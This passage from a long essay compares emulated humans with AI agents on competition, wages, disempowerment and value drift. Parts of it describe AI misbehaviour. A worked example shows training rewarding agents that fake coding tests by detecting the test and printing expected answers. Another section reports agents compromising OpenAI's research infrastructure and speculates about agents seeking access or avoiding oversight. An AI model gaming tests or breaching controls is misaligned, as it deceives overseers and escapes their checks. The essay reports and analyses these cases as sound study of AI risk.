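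Carlsmith describes a kind of rival that patient agents can't match, which he calls a locust. It wants only to grow and consume. If it can reach the next galaxy 1% faster by burning up this one, it will. A lineage that wanted the galaxy for anything else, even for making paperclips, would be reluctant to do that. Two ordinary rivals who were wasting resources in a race could agree to slow down, but a locust has no reason to agree, since it likes the race. Carlsmith also mentions more familiar handicaps for good people, who may refuse to lie or to use productive but cruel methods, and may have frail humans to protect. They also have to check that their successors share their values, a step that someone who doesn't care about this can skip.

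A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought the threat from locusts was smaller than this suggests. The commenter thought it about 80% likely that whoever reaches a galaxy first can defend it with few resources, and concluded that doing nothing about locusts would lose only about 20% of the future's value on average. The commenter had some doubt, because the most efficient structures in space may be easy targets. The estimate concerns space, where great distances protect the defender, but ems on Earth would share markets and power supplies with their competitors.

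### Changing what succeeds

Bostrom argues that winning a competition doesn't mean the winner deserved to win. If a plague killed every mammal, the germ would have proved fitter, but the result would still be terrible. He also argues that people can influence the outcome by changing the conditions that determine which minds spread.

A society could try to prevent single-minded competitors from appearing. Exact copying would stop random mutations, but uploads would still change as they learned, gained new abilities and combined modules in new ways. To prevent all this, the society might have to forbid experiments altogether. Prevention would also come too late, since some people alive today would gladly copy themselves, outsource their abilities and give up leisure if it helped them spread.

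Bostrom therefore prefers to change the financial incentives, by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that remain whole. A ban would be expensive, because outsourcing is by assumption the most efficient way to do many jobs. Suppose a conscious bookkeeper costs $5,000 a year and an outsourced one costs $4,500. A tax of $600 on each outsourced worker would make the conscious bookkeeper cheaper. In a trade where outsourcing saves $3,000, firms would still outsource, and their taxes could pay for the subsidies.

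Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that the hobbyists could look after themselves with their own money. Powerful competitors might rob them or persuade governments to pass unfair laws. Their descendants might lose interest in the old pleasures. If a million people want hobbyists to exist in the distant future, each may see that one contribution makes little difference and spend the money on something else.

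One country couldn't maintain such a tax for long, just as it couldn't maintain Hughes's wage laws, because untaxed countries would take the work and grow faster. Selection between firms would become selection between countries. A government that foresaw this might abandon the tax before losing anything. Bostrom therefore thinks only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top level, could control evolution. This could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or even a shared moral code that enforced itself. Shulman's loyal clans might also create one. So might a war, if the winners could bind themselves permanently to their alliance, but Bostrom thinks creating a singleton directly would be safer and less wasteful.

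He adds that a singleton could allow experiments and step in later if one went wrong. How long it could wait depends on the difference in growth rates. Suppose single-minded ems make up 1% of the population and double every week. If the hobbyists grow 10% more slowly, the single-minded ems will be half the population in about 15 months. If the difference is only 0.1%, it will take about 127 years. A cautious singleton could probably deal with the second case, but in the first it might still be collecting evidence when the hobbyists lost their majority.

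### Is a singleton necessary?

Assadi argues that strong cooperation between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders, might also stop competition from determining the future. In the 1970s, for example, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing by drawing lots for fishing spots and moving to the next spot each day, and they enforced the rules themselves. The ocean long protected foragers on the Andaman Islands from farmers who would probably have displaced them.

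Cooperation departs less from Bostrom than it seems to, because he would count a lasting worldwide alliance as a singleton. Defence is a real alternative, since a group that no one can conquer doesn't need anyone's agreement to keep its music. But safety from armies would not be enough, because a clan that sells its work to outsiders can still lose its income to cheaper workers.

Cooperation may also be easier between a few powers than between many. The *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* reports a talk by Morgan MacInnes, who argued that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell replied that if there are only two states, they can settle into an equilibrium that maintains their citizens' welfare. His reply is somewhat reassuring about a world dominated by two powers, but much less so about one with a thousand competing clans.

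Assadi offers a way to combine these possibilities into a rough probability. Suppose there is a 70% chance that no world government forms, a 60% chance that strong cooperation then fails too, and a 50% chance that defenders then have no strong advantage. The chance that all three protections are missing is 21%. If competition would certainly decide the future without them, the risk of a future that nobody chose is at least that high. The percentages here are only an illustration, but they show that dismissing the risk requires being very confident about at least one of the protections.

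A singleton could also be worse than the competition it prevents. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require limits on locusts and similar competitors, but he warns that the necessary control could lead to tyranny or stagnation. The highly stable institutions that Finnveden and colleagues describe could protect a dictator's tastes just as effectively as music. Sotala doubts that a singleton would work and expects humanity to disappear eventually.

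Given these dangers, the right policy also depends on how much keeping human values slows growth. If it slows growth by 10%, a world authority may be worth a serious risk of tyranny. If it slows growth by only 0.1%, watching what happens and using taxes or treaties where needed would make more sense. Nobody has measured this effect for any real value, and it probably differs between values. For example, curiosity may be productive enough to make up for the time it takes, while listening to music may not.

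### A future nobody chose

Assadi gives farming as a historical example of a change that nobody chose. Farmers got more food from each piece of land than foragers did, so their populations grew and they tended to win fights over territory. But early farmers were hungrier and sicker than foragers. Most people would probably have rejected the change if asked, yet over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer.

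Bostrom's scenarios could come about the same way, and much faster. The contract lawyer agrees to be copied because the copy will have a good life. Her successors accept edits because their rivals have, and later ones rent modules because renting is cheaper. The rented software does exactly what its customers want, and no AI deceives anyone, seizes power or pursues a goal its makers didn't intend.

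Bostrom shows only that such a path is possible, and its later steps are much less certain than the first. But if it ended in a world without consciousness, the lawyer would surely call that world worthless, and she would be right under almost every account of what makes life good. She might also call a world of constant work worthless, though the workers might tell her they were happy.

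## AI workers in the place of emulations

Bostrom's scenarios begin with people who upload themselves. Nobody has done this, but employers already have workers they can copy cheaply. These are AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks over many steps, such as writing and testing code. Most of the economics of ems also applies to agents, because it depends on copying and competition. The claims Hanson and others made about em values are harder to apply, because no agent began as a person.

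### Why Hanson expected ems first

In 2016 Hanson thought emulated humans were roughly a century away and human-level AI much further. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own field had come towards human ability in 20 years, and according to Slate Star Codex they typically said 5–10% of the way. At that rate the full distance would take 200 to 400 years, though Slate Star Codex gives Hanson's conclusion as at least 400. Hanson didn't expect more funding to speed this up much, because he thought progress increases less than proportionately with funding.

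Alexander thought Hanson was applying a double standard. Hanson set aside published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, which pointed to human-level AI in less than 50 years, and relied on informal conversations instead. For ems, he consulted no neuroscientists and cited a few hopeful articles by futurists. His evidence on funding came from a study of government spending on crop research, although private research money often achieves more. Alexander also argued that engineers seldom succeed by copying biology. The Wright brothers' first plane did not flap its wings, and power stations burn coal instead of imitating the chemistry of cells.

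Alexander was right about the order. Hanson's method also required researchers to estimate what fraction of the way their field had come, which they could do only if they knew how far it had to go. Someone working on translation in 2016 could hardly have known that one technique, training very large networks to predict text, would soon advance translation, programming and much else together. But Alexander also expected the first powerful AI to be "totally inhuman", and language models don't fit that forecast very well either, because they learn from human writing.

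Whether ems or advanced AI come first may matter for safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Alexander's review, noted that in Hanson's scenario ems would build advanced AI. Their speed would give them far more time to think about how to make it safe, though fierce competition might stop them from using that time. With AI arriving first, humans have to do this work at human speed, with help from the systems they are trying to make safe.

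### How much work agents do

Leading AI companies now publish figures on their own use of agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human labour by mid-August. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than humans had worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. By October the figure was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

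How often agents finish the tasks researchers give them is a better measure of their output than hours of running time. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the gain may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, since the mix of tasks changed. Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents managed 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the coding tasks for inference (running finished models), as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

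People still provide most of the direction. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote. Even so, in a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent was hypothetically willing to give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

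Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude leads. It estimates that this share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, which is a weakness. An outside evaluator, METR, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can check these findings only to a limited extent.

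So agents in late 2026 are well short of Hanson's ems, who could do any job their originals could do. They are more like a large staff of spurs with human managers.

### Copies with no original

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel developed the essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He imagines a firm in which every worker and manager is an AI that can do almost anything a human can. Patel is only 25% sure that real firms will work roughly like this. He says he isn't writing about emulations, but his examples sound like them, since he pictures a million copies of AI equivalents of Google's best engineers, with their judgement and experience intact.

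People on both sides of the parity claim can agree about most of the practical differences.

| | Em | AI worker |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A scan of one person | Training on many people's writing, then on tasks |
| Cost of one more copy | Hardware to run a whole brain | Hardware to run a model, which may be small |
| Saved state | A person who remembers a life | A trained model, which usually starts each new task afresh |
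| Speed | Set by hardware, about 1,000 times human speed in Hanson's typical case | Set by hardware, and very different from one task to another |
| Pooling what copies learn | Perhaps impossible | Possible in part, by training one model on many copies' work |
| Selection | Lenders and employers choose people to copy | Developers choose how to train, then customers choose among models |

The em surgeon's employer had to plan carefully so that each copy started the day rested. A company that runs language models gets a similar fresh start without such planning, because an ordinary conversation doesn't change the trained model and the next conversation starts from the same file.

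The biggest practical difference between AI workers and emulations may be that AIs can pool what their copies learn. Hanson doubted that anyone could merge what an em's copies had learned into one mind, and this was part of his case against Shulman's loyal clans. Patel expects a central AI in the role of Google's chief executive to send out specialised copies and absorb what they learn. He thinks a company might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on running that one mind, because a single good decision could be worth billions. Small specialists would be cheap, since their makers could "distil" them by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

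Patel also claims that every employee in a firm of copies would work only for its profits. That doesn't follow, because copies of one model may well agree with each other but could all agree on something the firm doesn't want. Patel sees a version of this problem with AI executives, who would know everything about the company while the shareholders would know as little as they do now.

Selection could act on whole firms if their workers were AIs. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that an excellent corporation can't fill every market with copies of itself because it consists of people, whom nobody can copy. An AI firm could copy its entire staff and its way of working, and Patel thinks profits and losses would determine which firms spread. He expects much larger firms but not necessarily a single one, because a company without competitors would lose its check on whether its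 plans were any good.

Customers do little to protect values in this process. Edith's clients never asked about her views on friendship, and a company that rents a coding agent has as little reason to ask about the agent's. The company will notice bad code and rudeness, but it probably won't notice a disposition that shows only in rare situations, and it may prefer a model that hides its failures well.

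### Where an AI's values come from

An em starts with all of its original's values, including ones that no employer wanted, while developers build an AI's values in stages.

Developers first train a network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. To do this well, the network has to learn how people reason, comfort each other and lie. At this stage it can continue a sermon or a ransom note equally well. Developers then train it towards one character, usually a helpful and honest assistant, by rewarding answers that human or AI judges prefer. Finally, they give it tasks whose results a program can check, and strengthen whatever led to a high score. This use of rewards is called reinforcement learning.

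The last stage can reward an agent for faking results. Suppose a developer trains on 100 coding tasks that a program marks as passed or failed. One version of an agent solves 80 and admits that it couldn't do the other 20. Another solves 75 and fakes the remaining 25, for example by writing code that recognises the test and prints the expected answer. If the program catches 15 of the fakes, the second version scores 85, and training will favour it even though the first solved more tasks. Unless the developer adds a penalty for faking, the program has to catch more than 20 of the 25 fakes for the honest version to score higher.

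An employer who chooses which ems to copy by their test scores could fill a firm with cheats, just as training an AI to score well on tests could produce a model that cheats. But the ems would be copies of people who already existed. Training changes the network at every step, so it can produce a disposition that nobody in the text it first learned from had, and it can do so without anyone noticing that they faced a choice about values.

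AI agents now help with the research that shapes later models. If an agent designs tasks or grades answers, a fault in its judgement can pass to its successor, much as Edith's clan could lose her attachment to her friends over several rounds of training. Human teachers can also pass on faults, but these vary from teacher to teacher, whereas all copies of a grader share the same ones.

### Are the learned values human?

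*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tried to measure what language models value by repeatedly asking them to choose between two outcomes and testing whether their choices fitted a single ranking. Larger models' choices fitted better, which suggests something more orderly than random imitation. Some models ranked outcomes in ways that no developer would have chosen. For example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, answered as if one Japanese life were worth about ten American ones.

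Experiments like this are seriously limited because a forced choice turns even a slight preference into a ranking. A model that would rate two lives equally if given that option may still pick one when the format requires it. Choices on a questionnaire may also differ from what an agent does in the middle of a job.

The argument for calling the learned values human is that models got them from human writing. A model can usually explain why breaking a promise to a dying friend is worse than breaking one to a bank, and it learned this from people who cared about the difference. But writing is only part of what formed those people. They had parents, bodies and friends before they could read, and a network may learn to write a letter of condolence without acquiring the motives that lead people to write one. Reinforcement learning then shifts the model towards whatever scores well, which may be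 very different from anything in the human writing.

A model's behaviour would be better evidence of its values than how well it talks about them. If it treats people decently in situations its training didn't cover, when it has no sign that anyone is watching and cheating would raise its score, its values are probably human in the way that matters to the people it deals with. If it stops treating them decently in those situations, it has learned only how decent people talk. Ems would need the same test after enough rounds of selection, but a newly scanned em has a record of behaviour from before anyone was training her.

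### Agents that broke the rules

OpenAI's September report describes a real case. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service that runs isolated computing environments for training. It later restored the service with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, which it links to "the recent Hugging Face incident" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data). Some other research continued under stronger controls.

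OpenAI describes its response in much more detail than the agents' behaviour, and does not explain in its report why the agents behaved as they did. Two possible explanations would call for different responses. Agents rewarded in training for finishing tasks may treat a security barrier as just another obstacle, like a missing file. Or training may have given them a lasting aim, such as getting more access or avoiding oversight, that they pursue whenever they can. To tell these apart, researchers could put the same barrier in front of agents whose task doesn't require crossing it. Agents that leave it alone are probably just too persistent in their tasks, while agents that cross it anyway may have a lasting aim, which is a worse problem.

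If the milder explanation is right and the agents are persistent rather than ambitious, they can still do as much damage, but they are less alien. A devoted em who picked a lock to meet a deadline would show the same fault, and she might regret it afterwards. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to safely reach the point where AI improves itself without human help, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor.

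### Is anyone there?

The largest disputed difference is consciousness. Chalmers's argument from Dave's gradual upload doesn't extend to a language model, because the model's network is structured differently from a brain and didn't begin as a conscious person's brain. Someone can therefore accept the argument about Dave and still be undecided about whether AI is conscious. Caplan's doubts about ems apply equally to AI.

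Asking an AI whether it is conscious doesn't help much. Its training text is full of people describing what they feel, so it could learn to write such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Developers can also train it to say that it is conscious, or that it isn't. An em's testimony is slightly better evidence, because she would have learned as a human to use these words for her own experience. But engineers would have built her to keep using them.

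If AIs are conscious, it isn't obvious which thing has the experiences. With emulations, each running copy of a scanned person is a single candidate. A trained model may be handling a million conversations at once, each without access to the others and over within minutes. These might be a million brief minds, like spurs, or something with no human equivalent.

### Wages below subsistence

AI has the same effect on human wages whether or not it is conscious. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) uses a standard formula for an economy's output, *Y = ALᵃKᵇ*, where *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and railways, *A* is the level of technology, and *a* and *b* are positive numbers that add up to at most 1. An AI that can do every human job counts as an extra worker. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is *aALᵃ⁻¹Kᵇ*.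 Since *a* is below 1, adding workers lowers the wage unless capital or technology grows too.

Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4. If AI multiplies the labour force by 100 and nothing else changes, wages fall to about 16% of their old level. If capital also grows a hundredfold, wages stay the same. This is why Barnett thinks wages could rise or fall in the short run. The supply of computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge job, so AI workers could outnumber the tools available to them. But AI could also help to build the tools, and it could speed up research enough to raise wages.

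Barnett is more pessimistic about the long run, because nobody can manufacture land. If land's share is 0.1 and capital's exponent is 0.3, a hundredfold increase in both labour and capital lowers wages to 63% of their earlier level, unless technology improves by about 58%. He argues that technology can't keep improving forever. Growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by around 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, adding workers will lower pay, as it did before the Industrial Revolution.

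In a purely human economy, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and the scarcity of survivors pushes wages back up. AI removes this floor because, as with Edith's copies, the wage falls towards the cost of running the cheapest worker, and an AI may cost far less to run than a human needs to live on. Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

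Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a task where they give up less by doing it than an AI would. Barnett agrees that this guarantees gains from trade, but not wages high enough to live on. If an AI costs 50 cents an hour to run and works ten times as fast as a person, and there are plenty of AIs to hire, nobody will pay the person more than about five cents an hour.

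Barnett forecasts wages, not welfare. People could live well on dividends, state support or charity, much as Hanson hoped they would in the age of ems. All three depend on people keeping enough power to hold on to them.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) doubt that people would keep that power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that humanity could lose control of its future without a sudden takeover. Economies, governments and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they depended on people. Firms needed workers, states needed taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people passed them on. AI can gradually remove each of these needs. A firm that keeps people in jobs AI could do falls behind its rivals, and so does a country that requires its firms to keep them.

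Losses in one area then lead to losses in another. People who earn nothing have less to spend on politics, while highly automated firms have more. A government funded by those firms has less reason to listen to citizens, so it may not protect their incomes. This is the nearest AI equivalent of Bostrom's scenarios, and it could end in something like Alexander's ascended economy. But here the people who lose out are biological humans, whose values need not have changed.

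OpenAI provides a small example of how hard it is to hold back one part of a competitive system. In August 2026, it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the drop. The restriction did what OpenAI intended, since it applied only to Astra. But rules on one kind of AI, or in one country, may similarly move work elsewhere without reducing it by much.

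One common objection is that humans will own the AIs, and AIs that do what their owners want should warn people who are losing control and help them keep it. That would probably deal with mistakes. It helps less with races, in which everyone can see the danger but anyone who slows down alone falls behind, though honest AI advisers might make agreements easier to negotiate and check. Another objection is that the argument adds little to older worries, because AIs that ignored people's wish to keep control would simply be misaligned. But an AI can serve a company's directors faithfully and still harm people who own no shares in it, and Kulveit and colleagues are most convincing about those people.

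A reader of Patel's essay raised a different objection, that a firm that replaces its engineers also gets rid of people who buy things. This would hurt firms that sell to wage earners, but it wouldn't stop automation, since owners, governments and other automated firms could buy instead.

States don't always neglect people whose labour they don't need. Norway shares its oil wealth widely, while the rulers of some other oil states keep much of theirs. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, so its citizens could insist on a share. If Norway is the right comparison, people would do best to secure a claim on AI's profits while employers and governments still need their work.

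## What a verdict on emulations implies for AI

A right to a share of AI's profits would protect people's incomes, but they would still have to decide whether to mind what the AIs had come to value. Hanson thinks they should mind no more than they would about the values of their own distant descendants. The em cases show what a person commits to by agreeing with him.

### Hanson's argument about AI fear

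Hanson has used this comparison for more than a decade. In a comment on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Hanson (2012) took Muehlhauser and Salamon's warning about AI and replaced the AI with "descendant". In the altered version, people can't bargain with descendants who do everything better than they do, and these descendants might destroy what people value by accident unless someone has programmed them to preserve it.

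*AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (Hanson, 2023) gives the full argument. It appeared in April 2023, when ChatGPT had just made human-like AI seem real to the public. It assumes that human cultures can vary enormously, as anthropologists have found; that cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at roughly the pace of technology and the economy; and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold within a century or so. If all this is true, human descendants will soon have values very unlike ours, even if nobody builds AI. At 50 times the present pace, a decade would bring as much change as five centuries do now. Many people would live to meet these descendants, who would be more powerful than them and might be in conflict with them.

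Hanson compares this default future with the scenario that frightens people most, in which a single AI suddenly improves itself, conquers the world and kills everyone. He finds three main differences. Engineers build the AI from metal and mathematics, rather than conceiving and raising it as parents do a child. The AI scenario happens much faster, which he considers implausible. And a lone AI would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of the people it had overtaken. He admits that even in the default future, older people's hope of living quietly off their investments is "far from assured". One reader complained that he gave too little prominence to the fact that everybody dies in the AI scenario.

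Hanson gives his reasons for expecting AIs to be fairly familiar in two Quillette essays. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he argues that companies will shape AIs to fill roles that humans fill now, so AIs will have to think and act roughly as humans do. Makers and customers suffer most of the harm when an AI misbehaves, so they have reason to test it in unusual situations. In the later essay, he counts as a person's "genes" anything in them that shapes how their descendants behave. He argues that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years, and that people are now passing them on to AIs, including their humour, art and laws. He compares stopping AI to forbidding anyone to leave Earth because space settlers might one day outnumber the people who stayed, even though the settlers would be descendants of people living on Earth now.

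Hanson defines descent so broadly that, in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he counts even a novel as a descendant of its author. He thinks the descendants most worth supporting are those that inherit the most from us, need our help the most, do the least harm to other descendants and seem likely to spread widely. He thinks advanced AIs do well by these standards. But the AI that people fear would fail the standard about harm, and Bostrom's single-minded competitors would do very well on the one about spreading.

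Part of the case has also become less plausible. In 2023 Hanson wrote in Quillette that AIs were at least decades from replacing humans in most job tasks. OpenAI's agents already finish many research tasks without help, and the company's testing didn't stop some of them from compromising its own infrastructure. Faster progress doesn't undermine his main argument, because it would only make descendants strange sooner.

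### Carlsmith's reconstruction and reply

Hanson often says that people who worry about AI "other" it, meaning that they treat it as a hostile outsider because it is different. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, sets out the accusation in three steps:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments or take property, and more likely to have values that would make the future almost worthless.
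2. Neither of these beliefs is true.
3. Their greater fear of AIs is therefore an arbitrary preference for their own group.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2. Hanson defends this step by arguing that AIs will be less strange than people fear and that future humans will be stranger than people expect.

Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from saying that AIs will fit into the human economy to saying that they will have human-like values. An AI bookkeeper could pass a client's checks for accuracy, politeness and punctuality whether it cared about the client, about its score or about nothing at all. The em cases support Carlsmith, because the ten million em bookkeepers fit their economy perfectly and, in the process, lost nearly everything else their original cared about.

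Hanson expects the law and the fear of being the next victim to restrain AIs as well as ems. Carlsmith doubts that these incentives would still protect humans if AIs held most of the hard power, since someone has to be strong enough to punish offenders. Caplan raised much the same doubt about ems in his argument about conflict, so the objection is a reason to fear any newcomers who become powerful enough, whether they are AIs or ems.

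Carlsmith takes more seriously the claim that future humans will be strange, though he suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified ancient Greeks would be by modern values if they had time to reflect. If Hanson is right, human values would drift even without AI until later people made a world worthless by our standards. Someone who cares about the future would then have a reason to want more control over human change, and it would be odd to conclude that they should worry less about AI.

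Hanson might ask whether we aren't glad that the Greeks left us free to differ from them. Carlsmith answers that nearly anyone would be glad that their ancestors didn't create someone else instead, even beings who wanted to fill the world with suffering. He thinks a better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, after reflection, that they hadn't made us more Greek. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by Aristotle's own standards. Hanson can't make much use of this defence of letting values change, because he thinks reasoning had little to do with how they changed. On his account, the Greeks would still be horrified after thinking it over.

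Carlsmith also rejects the idea that influencing future values always means brainwashing someone. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only to make paperclips. A bystander pushes the boulder towards another button, which creates Bill, who has moral principles. Nobody has brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Carlsmith concedes that AI training is less innocent, since developers don't create a mind from scratch. Editing an em is worse still, because the engineers remove values that an existing person already holds. Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling future people, though he rejects much of Hanson's argument.

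### Core values and instrumental values

In a conversation that Lantz paraphrases, the AI researcher Katja Grace gave Hanson a reason to think that human values had changed less than he claimed. She distinguished instrumental values, which people hold because they lead to something else, from core values such as experiencing happiness. Instrumental values may change a great deal while core values hardly change. For instance, she wouldn't mind if her taste in food changed, but she would still want to eat food she liked.

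Hanson replied that ancient people cared much less about happiness than people do now. He also doubted that people know which of their values are the core ones. Someone may want both profits and friends without knowing which they want for the sake of the other. And he asked how general a value has to be before its loss matters. A music lover might accept losing a song if hip hop survived, losing hip hop if music survived, or even losing music if people enjoyed something equally difficult and expressive. Hanson saw no principle for choosing where to stop. Grace answered that people have a reason to preserve whatever they actually value. She was also fairly sure she wouldn't like a world where nothing happened except that a number in a ledger got bigger.

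Grace can be right about the ledger without a full theory of what she values. Her distinction between core and instrumental values is less useful for predicting which values will last, because a value can be core for a person but instrumental for the process that selects that person. Edith loves her friends for their own sake, but employers keep copying a woman with friends only because her contracts are cheaper. If her friendships stopped saving employers money, friendless rivals would replace her copies, however much she loved her friends. Hanson is probably right that useful values will survive, but many of the things Grace wants to keep may not stay useful.

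Hanson and Grace also disagreed about consciousness. Hanson suggested that makers could cheaply add an "experience" module to every AI to attract customers who wanted conscious ones. Grace wasn't sure that this was feasible, and thought people might prefer assistants and cooks who felt nothing. Another problem with Hanson's proposal is that if customers can't tell whether an AI has experiences, its maker can save money by selling one that only seems to have them.

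### The cases side by side

Someone judging a future could ask whether its inhabitants are conscious and content, and whether it still contains particular human goods such as friendship, music and play. They could also ask whether the inhabitants descend from us, and whether earlier people would accept what the inhabitants had become. Below are rough answers for the em cases and for misaligned AI, several of which are open to dispute.

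| Case | Conscious welfare | Particular human goods | Descent from us | Acceptance by those who came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's copied lawyer | Probably good | Kept as far as they pay for themselves | Direct copy | She agrees to each copy; the lawyers she displaces may not |
| Workers in *The Age of Em* | Probably decent | Love, friendship and religion survive; most free time and child-rearing don't | Direct copy | Hanson accepts it, Alexander doesn't |
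| Spurs | Good for a day, unless deletion is death | Remembered, with no time to enjoy them | Direct copy | Volunteers do; many other people wouldn't |
| Loyal clans | Unknown | Whatever the saved copy valued | Copy, after rounds of selection | Founders would, if the clan fixed its values early |
| Heavily edited ems | Bliss or misery, as the employer chooses | Almost all gone | Copy with much removed | Few people would |
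| Bostrom's minds taken apart | Possibly none | None | Only a history that leads back to people | Almost nobody would |
| Misaligned AI | Unknown | Uncertain, perhaps few | Through human writing and culture | No, by definition |

Every em case begins with a human, yet the results range from a life many people would be glad to have to a world with nobody in it. Descent from humans therefore can't be what makes a future good. This is a problem for Hanson when he offers descent as a reason not to worry about AI, and just as much for anyone who would trust ems simply because they used to be human.

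Welfare and particular human goods don't always go together either. An employer could keep an edited em blissfully happy without giving her any friends, and Bostrom's world of constant work might have contented workers but no music. A person who cares only about how minds feel might prefer either of these to the lawyer's world. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering might prefer AIs that feel nothing to ems whose employers can make them miserable.

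The comparison is a little unfair to AI. A misaligned AI is by definition one its makers would reject, so the last column doesn't show how bad it would be. Its row also covers a huge range of possible minds, while each em case describes a fairly specific future. A more informative comparison would match an em with an AI that behaves the same way and wants the same things, like the AI bookkeeper that cares only about its ledgers.

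### Origin and competition

An em economy changes only the competition that minds face, while an AI economy also changes their origin. Separating the two effects fully would also require imagining worlds in which ems or AIs had agreed to limit competition. Someone could then score each of the four worlds out of 100 by how much of what she values it would keep.

| Origin of the minds | Coordinated world | Competitive world |
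|---|---|---|
| Human (ems) | 90 | 30 |
| AI | 60 | 20 |

With these invented scores, competition lowers the score by 60 points among ems and 40 among AIs. An AI origin lowers it by 30 points in a coordinated world but only 10 in a competitive one, because competition has already destroyed most of what a human origin would have protected. If she compared only the competitive worlds, she might wrongly conclude that it hardly matters whether minds begin as human. This limits what em economies can show about AI, because nearly all the ones that people have described are competitive.

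Cases of ems in a competitive world, such as the copied lawyer or Bostrom's uploads, show that people could lose a great deal even without AI. How much they would lose depends partly on how much human values slow growth. These cases don't rule out AI adding to the danger.

Ems in a coordinated world might live under Hughes's rules, or under a treaty between loyal clans. If their values still became unrecognisable after a few thousand subjective years, competition couldn't be the main reason, and long lives or free editing would be more likely causes. If their values stayed humane, rules plus a human starting point would have been enough. But an agreement to stop competing doesn't commit anyone to making something good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers the idea that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the value available, unless people make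 a serious joint effort to reach the best ones. It argues that this is no reason to despair, because very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to make them.

AIs in a competitive world are the hardest case to learn from, because if they turned out badly, that alone wouldn't show whether their origin or their circumstances were the cause. Better alignment would remove only part of the problem. Carlsmith's 2025 talk distinguishes the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue good aims from any disadvantage that comes with the aims themselves. Developers could remove the first entirely, and their AI could still lose business to a less scrupulous one.

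Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, is more hopeful about this combination. He extends to AIs his argument that competition produced cooperative values, and thinks they would have a head start. People wrote about kindness, duty and justice to teach these values to each other, so language models have already learned the ideas from text, and nobody has to work out how to give AIs the innate drives behind them. His condition that power be roughly equal may also be less strict than it sounds, because even the most powerful AI could be weaker than everyone else combined. He explains convincingly why AIs would understand human values, but understanding a value is not a strong reason to keep it when it becomes a disadvantage.

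AIs in a coordinated world would be free of that pressure. If a single AI were in charge, nothing would force it to give up music or friendship, so the result would depend almost entirely on what it cared about. An AI's origin matters most in this case, and a mistake in its training could be hardest to correct. Forethought has nevertheless made a case for handing decisions to AIs that are willing to revise their values after careful philosophical thought. It argues that if AIs instead locked in something close to current human values, the world would probably lose almost all of its potential value. Someone would still have to judge whether an AI's revised values were an improvement or mere drift, and humans might not be able to follow its reasons.

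### Why parity alone settles nothing

Someone who accepts the parity claim believes that AI futures and human futures are about equally good or bad, but she still doesn't know how good either is. Suppose she had given the human future a score of 80 and the AI future a score of 10. To accept parity, she has to revise at least one score, and it makes sense to revise mainly the one she was less sure of. If her margin of error was 5 points for the human future and 30 for the AI future, the standard way of combining two such estimates gives both futures about 78, so she can worry less about AI. If the margins were reversed, both would get about 12, and she should start worrying about the human future.

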